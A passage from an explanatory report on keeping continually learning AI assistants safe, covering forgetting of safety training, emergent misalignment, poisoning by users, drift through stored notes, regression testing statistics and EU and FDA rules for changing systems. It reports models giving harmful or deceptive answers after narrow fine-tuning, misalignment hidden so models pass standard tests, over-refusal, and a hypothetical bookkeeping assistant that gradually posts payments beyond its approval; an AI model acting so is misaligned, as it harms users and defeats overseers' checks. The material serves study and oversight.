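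FRPO also protected a skill unrelated to safety. The researchers trained two versions of a model, one with GRPO and one with FRPO, to about 73% on a mathematics test, then taught both to write code. The GRPO version's mathematics score fell to 42.3%, and the FRPO version's fell to 64.5%. Both did equally well at coding.

This result is promising, and FRPO needs no more computation than GRPO. But the protection covers only policies within the chosen divergence, and a long series of updates could eventually move the model outside it. The main experiments tested a single later round of training.

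### Emergent misalignment

Training can also produce bad behaviour that the model didn't show before. In 2025, Betley and co-authors fine-tuned GPT-4o only on code with security flaws. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment and have since produced it with other training material, including incorrect medical and financial advice.

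A model that has only forgotten how to refuse gives harmful help when someone asks for it, while a model with emergent misalignment can give it in response to an innocent question. The causes also seem to differ. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that Betley and co-authors saw no emergent misalignment after training on secure code, or on flawed code presented as educational material. If forgetting were the only cause, that training should have done similar damage.

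Domingues and colleagues tested eight models on thirteen sets of training data known to cause the problem. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and dangerous advice, and left out questions on the subject of the training. Each score is the rise in bad behaviour divided by the largest possible rise, so a change from 10% to 55% scores 0.5. The average score was 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B, 0.306 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.079 for Gemma 4 31B. Models trained on good answers to the same prompts scored close to zero. Overall refusal rates changed by less than seven percentage points in every model, which is further evidence that the problem is more than a loss of refusals.

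The newest model, Qwen3.8 27B, scored only 0.001. It may not be safer, however, because its unusual design meant that the adapter the researchers trained did not apply to much of the network. Gemma 4 had a low average but scored 0.425 for deception. The researchers trained each combination of model and data only once.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, rather than the model taking on an evil persona, as one popular explanation has it. They took 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations and used the original model's internal representations to measure how far each prompt was from the bad training examples. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. When they instead told a model to play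 an evil character, distance made no difference to how harmful its answers were. Misalignment also fell by about half when they rewrote the training advice as code with the same content.

If Li and colleagues are right, bad bookkeeping lessons would do the most damage to the model's responses to similar requests, such as other questions about office work. That would give a developer some idea of where to look for it.

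### Learning people's faults

People at work cut corners. The accountant might split a large purchase into two invoices so that neither needs her manager's approval. Behavioural cloning would teach the assistant to do the same. The assistant might also become less honest in other ways through emergent misalignment.

The experiments probably exaggerate this danger for ordinary recordings. Betley and co-authors' training data contained only flawed code, while most of an accountant's work is sound. But flawed code is the kind of thing careless people produce without meaning any harm.

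The result with educational material suggests that context can help. If a reviewer marks the split invoice as a breach of the rules, the assistant might learn to recognize a breach without learning to commit one. Physical Intelligence's robots learn similarly from bad actions labeled "negative". But Domingues and colleagues warn that some remedies only hide emergent misalignment, so a model passes the standard tests but misbehaves in certain contexts.

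A system that learns from approval can become sycophantic, as the GPT-4o update showed. When Domingues and colleagues trained models on sycophantic answers, other kinds of bad behaviour also rose, by an average of 0.33 on their scale, more than twice the effect of training on incorrect financial advice.

Some users may supply bad examples on purpose. Qi and colleagues found that very few bad examples were enough to remove most of a model's refusals, and that filters on the training data often missed them. They also found that a model could pass an ordinary safety test afterwards and still be unsafe. If the developer trains one shared model on everyone's data, a few users could affect all the others. Storing what the model learns from each firm in a separate adapter would confine the damage to that firm.

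### Drift without any training

An assistant that stores its lessons as text keeps all its safety training, but the notes can change its behaviour. Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, has argued that memory changes alignment because an agent that keeps learning can acquire beliefs and habits that nobody tested before its release.

Each step can look reasonable. While rushing to close the books in March, the accountant tells the assistant to post small entries without asking her. It writes in its notes, "She prefers not to be asked about small entries." In May it posts a larger entry, she doesn't object, and it drops the word "small" from the note. By autumn it is posting payments that she should have approved. Nobody asked it to break a rule, and no single note would alarm a reader.

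The experiments in which agents copied mistakes from their stored examples give this story some indirect support, since they measured how well agents did their work rather than how safely they behaved. In Li and colleagues' comparison, an instruction to play an evil character affected answers on every subject, while bad training mainly affected answers on subjects similar to the training. A bad standing note might likewise affect everything the assistant does.

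The accountant can undo this kind of drift by deleting the bad notes, but only while there are few enough for someone to read.

### What a frozen model can't learn

Freezing the weights also preserves a model's faults. The assistant's training may not have covered the firm's rule that large payments need two signatures, or last month's change to the law on some transaction. An experienced colleague's corrections could teach it precautions that its developer never thought of.

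Further training can make a model safer, as copying good responses did for Mistral, although the model then refused too many requests. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado partly corrected this by raising the share of harmless requests among the stored examples from 30% to 50%. In the two orders they tried, the model then refused 11 to 15 percentage points fewer of the difficult harmless requests, but also fulfilled 1 to 6 points more of the harmful ones.

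The same update can also fix one fault and create another. The original Llama model refused 72.4% of the difficult harmless requests, but after training on three harmless tasks it refused only 11.1%. Most users would have welcomed this change and had no reason to notice that the model now fulfilled 38.3% of harmful requests, up from 5.8%.

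## How can a system that keeps changing be tested and approved?

Suppose the developer of the accountant's assistant tests it in January and finds that it refuses to backdate invoices. By the end of June it has had about 150 nightly updates, so the January result describes a model that nobody uses any more. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* raises the same concern about medical devices, where an algorithm that keeps learning could diverge from the version the regulator reviewed.

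The problem is much larger if the assistant learns separately for each customer. With 1,000 customers and nightly updates, the developer produces 365,000 versions a year. Testing each version on 1,000 questions means marking 365 million answers a year. Software can mark many of them, but a general test won't cover what each firm has taught its version. Only the accountant's firm knows how its clients' books should look, and it may have just 40 checked examples.

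### A cautious update cycle

Developers and researchers have used most of the following precautions separately. Together they would make a reasonable cycle for the accountant's assistant:

1. Filter the lessons and log them. The software drops polite thanks and other unclear reactions, and keeps corrections that the accountant was able to check. In Kongsilp's simulated shop, a single night of training on failed attempts was often enough to ruin a small model. The log links each lesson to the updates that used it, so the developer can look for the cause of a later fault.
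2. Train a removable adapter on a frozen base model. It is safer to start from the same base each time and train on all the lessons kept so far than to build on last night's adapter. Physical Intelligence restarted its robots' training from the original model in each round to avoid drift. The cost is that training takes longer as the log grows.
3. Run fixed tests of old skills and safety behaviour. Cursor tests each new version of Composer for regressions before deploying it, and Guo and colleagues tested their model on 200 harmful requests after every round. The people who adjust the training should not see some of the questions. Otherwise, after a hundred updates, they will have settled on methods that suit those particular questions.
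4. Limit how far the outputs may move. The software compares the new model's outputs on old tasks with those of the original release, and rejects the update if the KL divergence is too large. Researchers often use such a limit as a penalty during training, but there is little documented practice of using one to decide on a release.
5. Release the update to a few users first. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a European think tank on regulation, describes two common practices. In an A/B test, the developer sends randomly selected users the new version and compares the results with the current one. In a private preview, selected business customers try it early. An adapter for a single firm has no wider group of users to try it on, but it could redo last month's books, where the accountant already knows the right entries.
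6. Keep the means to go back. The developer can remove the new adapter and put back an earlier one. But this doesn't correct the entries that the assistant posted in the meantime. The developer must also remove the bad lessons from the log, or the next night's training will bring the fault back.

The limit in step 4 is more useful as an alarm than as a guarantee, because a limit strict enough to guarantee performance would block almost every useful update. By the formula that Luo and colleagues proved, ruling out a loss of more than one percentage point on answers of up to 200 tokens would require an average divergence of at most a millionth of a nat per token.

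A trial with a few users is only as good as its measurements, as OpenAI found with its sycophantic GPT-4o update.

### How small a loss can a test detect?

Suppose the assistant answers 90% of 1,000 test questions correctly. The questions are only a sample of those it might face, so the score has a standard error of

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0095

or 0.95 percentage points. Chance alone often moves a score by that much, so a real drop of one point would be invisible.

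If the developer tests the old and new versions on separate sets of questions, both scores contain this error. For a drop d to equal two standard errors of the difference, each set needs

n = 4 × 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / d²

questions. With d = 0.01, that is 7,200. Even then, a true drop of one point would produce a measured drop below the threshold about half the time. To catch it four times out of five, the developer needs about 14,500 questions in each set.

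Giving both versions the same questions usually helps, because the difficulty of the questions no longer adds noise. Only the answers that change matter. If a share a of the answers goes from right to wrong, and a share b goes from wrong to right, the number of questions needed is

n = 4 × (a + b − d²) / d²

All three updates below lower accuracy by one point:

| Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Questions needed |
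|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | about 1,200 |
| 5% | 4% | about 3,600 |
| 10% | 9% | about 7,600 |

The last row offers no saving over separate sets. Some real updates change that many answers. In Harmon and colleagues' tests, Meta's instruction training changed more than a fifth of Llama 3.1's answers. One night's lessons should change far fewer, so this kind of comparison suits nightly updates.

A test that detects no drop is also only weak evidence that there wasn't one. If two versions get the same score on separate sets of 1,000 questions, the developer can rule out only losses greater than about 2.7 points. Similarly, a model that refuses all 300 harmful requests in a safety test could still fulfil about one in a hundred, at 95% confidence. With the firm's 40 checked examples, the standard error is 4.7 points, so the test would detect only a very large change.

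Small losses are most dangerous when they repeat. A loss of 0.1 points a night would add up to 36.5 points in a year. Detecting one night's loss with separate question sets would take 720,000 questions per set. Even with a perfect test, a developer who rejects only updates that score more than one point below the previous night's version would accept all of these updates.

Testers can catch this gradual loss by comparing each new version with the original release as well as with the previous night's version. After 27 nights the total loss would be 2.7 points, which a comparison using two sets of 1,000 questions can just detect. The limit on changes in outputs should also be measured from the original release, because changes small enough to pass each night can add up to a large one.

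Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If the developer tests 40 skills every night and investigates any that falls by two standard errors, there is about a 60% chance of at least one alarm on a night when nothing has changed. Requiring a second test on fresh questions would remove most of these but would add a delay.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has specific rules for "high-risk" systems that keep learning. High-risk systems include safety components of certain products, as well as systems used for listed purposes in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. An assistant that does ordinary bookkeeping is probably not high-risk, but one that ranked the firm's job applicants would be.

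artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* requires developers to minimize the risk that a system's biased outputs will shape its later inputs, and to address any feedback loops that remain. A hiring tool could easily create such a loop. If it ranks older applicants low, the firm hires few of them, and the next round of training contains little evidence that older people do the job well. An assistant that copies last year's estimates from its own finished entries has the same problem, although the rule would not cover it.

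Before selling a high-risk system, the provider (usually the developer) must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn, the European Commission's *Article 43* doesn't count changes as substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires this documentation to explain how the system will keep meeting the requirements as it changes, and to include signed and dated test reports covering the planned changes.

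For most of the listed purposes, including hiring, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so the requirement is less strict than it may sound. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the Act also doesn't specify how detailed the description of planned changes must be. A provider therefore has a reason to describe them broadly, since a very narrow description would require a new assessment whenever the system learned something nobody foresaw. But too broad a description would defeat the purpose of the assessment.

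CERRE argues that learning from users must stay within the limits set in the original risk assessment, and gives examples where the boundary is unclear. A retailer retrains its hiring tool on the latest twelve months of applications. The data is of the same kind as before, but the tool's accuracy may shift a little between demographic groups. Whether that is routine maintenance or a substantial modification is debatable. (CERRE's series of papers received support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, which have an interest in the answer.)

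In another of its examples, one hospital system estimates how risky an operation will be for each patient, and a second uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. An update, properly planned by the provider, makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients. But the second system was tested with the old estimates, so its alarms may become less reliable even though it has not changed. Testing each system separately would miss this. The accountant's office could have the same problem if a payment system relied on how confident her assistant was in each entry.

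None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for systems covered by product-safety law. Most high-risk systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, which gives companies a reason not to change existing systems.

### Change plans for medical devices in the United States

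The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has more experience of approving changes in advance. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how the maker of an AI-enabled medical device can submit a plan for future updates along with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those updates without a new submission for each.

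*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (Paulsen, Jacobs and Adebowale, 2025), a set of slides from an FDA webinar, describes the three parts of a plan in detail. The first part lists the changes and states whether they will happen automatically or by hand, and on every device or only at some locations. The second sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with pass marks fixed beforehand and test data kept separate from training data. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

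In one example, an imaging system highlights possible cancers, and its plan for changes allows faster detection as long as accuracy stays above a set level. The maker retrains the model to run 20% faster with statistically equivalent accuracy and doesn't need to make a new submission. But the maker must apply again to use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug, because the plan didn't mention that change.

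*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made under the authorised plan for Fibresolve, a system that helps to diagnose a lung-scarring disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. The new version had to meet the same targets for overall accuracy as the original, on a locked test set containing no patients from the training data. The maker also had to show that the update was non-inferior for subgroups of patients, meaning that it was not worse than the previous version by more than a set margin. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the maker, because a test too small to detect a loss would also be too small to establish non-inferiority.

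Fibresolve's model stays fixed between updates, so it is an example of planned retraining, not of learning from each day's work. The National Law Review notes that the FDA's guidance also covers changes that software makes automatically, or "continuous learning". But Paulsen and colleagues advise makers to include in a plan only a few specific changes that they can test. What an accountant will teach an assistant is hard to list in advance. A plan could perhaps specify that the assistant will learn suppliers' billing habits, post only to expense accounts, and stop updating if its accuracy falls below 95%, but the plan could not cover whatever else she decides to teach.

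*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* similarly objects that change plans help only with changes the maker can foresee. It also reports that the cost of reassessment often leads makers to sell devices in Europe with models that don't change. These models may still become less accurate as patients and medical practice change.

### Developers' own policies

The safety policies of leading AI developers deal mainly with dangerous capabilities. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which has since been revised, called for a new full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. A model updated every night could go through about 180 versions before reaching the six-month threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covered incremental updates that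 brought an unexpectedly large rise in capability, as well as major changes in deployment, such as allowing customers to fine-tune a model.

A model that slowly stops refusing to help with fraud, after months of harmless bookkeeping lessons, might not meet any of these conditions, because it hasn't become more capable. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good, which is closer to what this case requires. That promise depends on people reviewing each release, which is feasible for a few updates a month to one shared model. People couldn't review 1,000 customers' adapters every night, so most of those decisions would have to be based on automatic tests.
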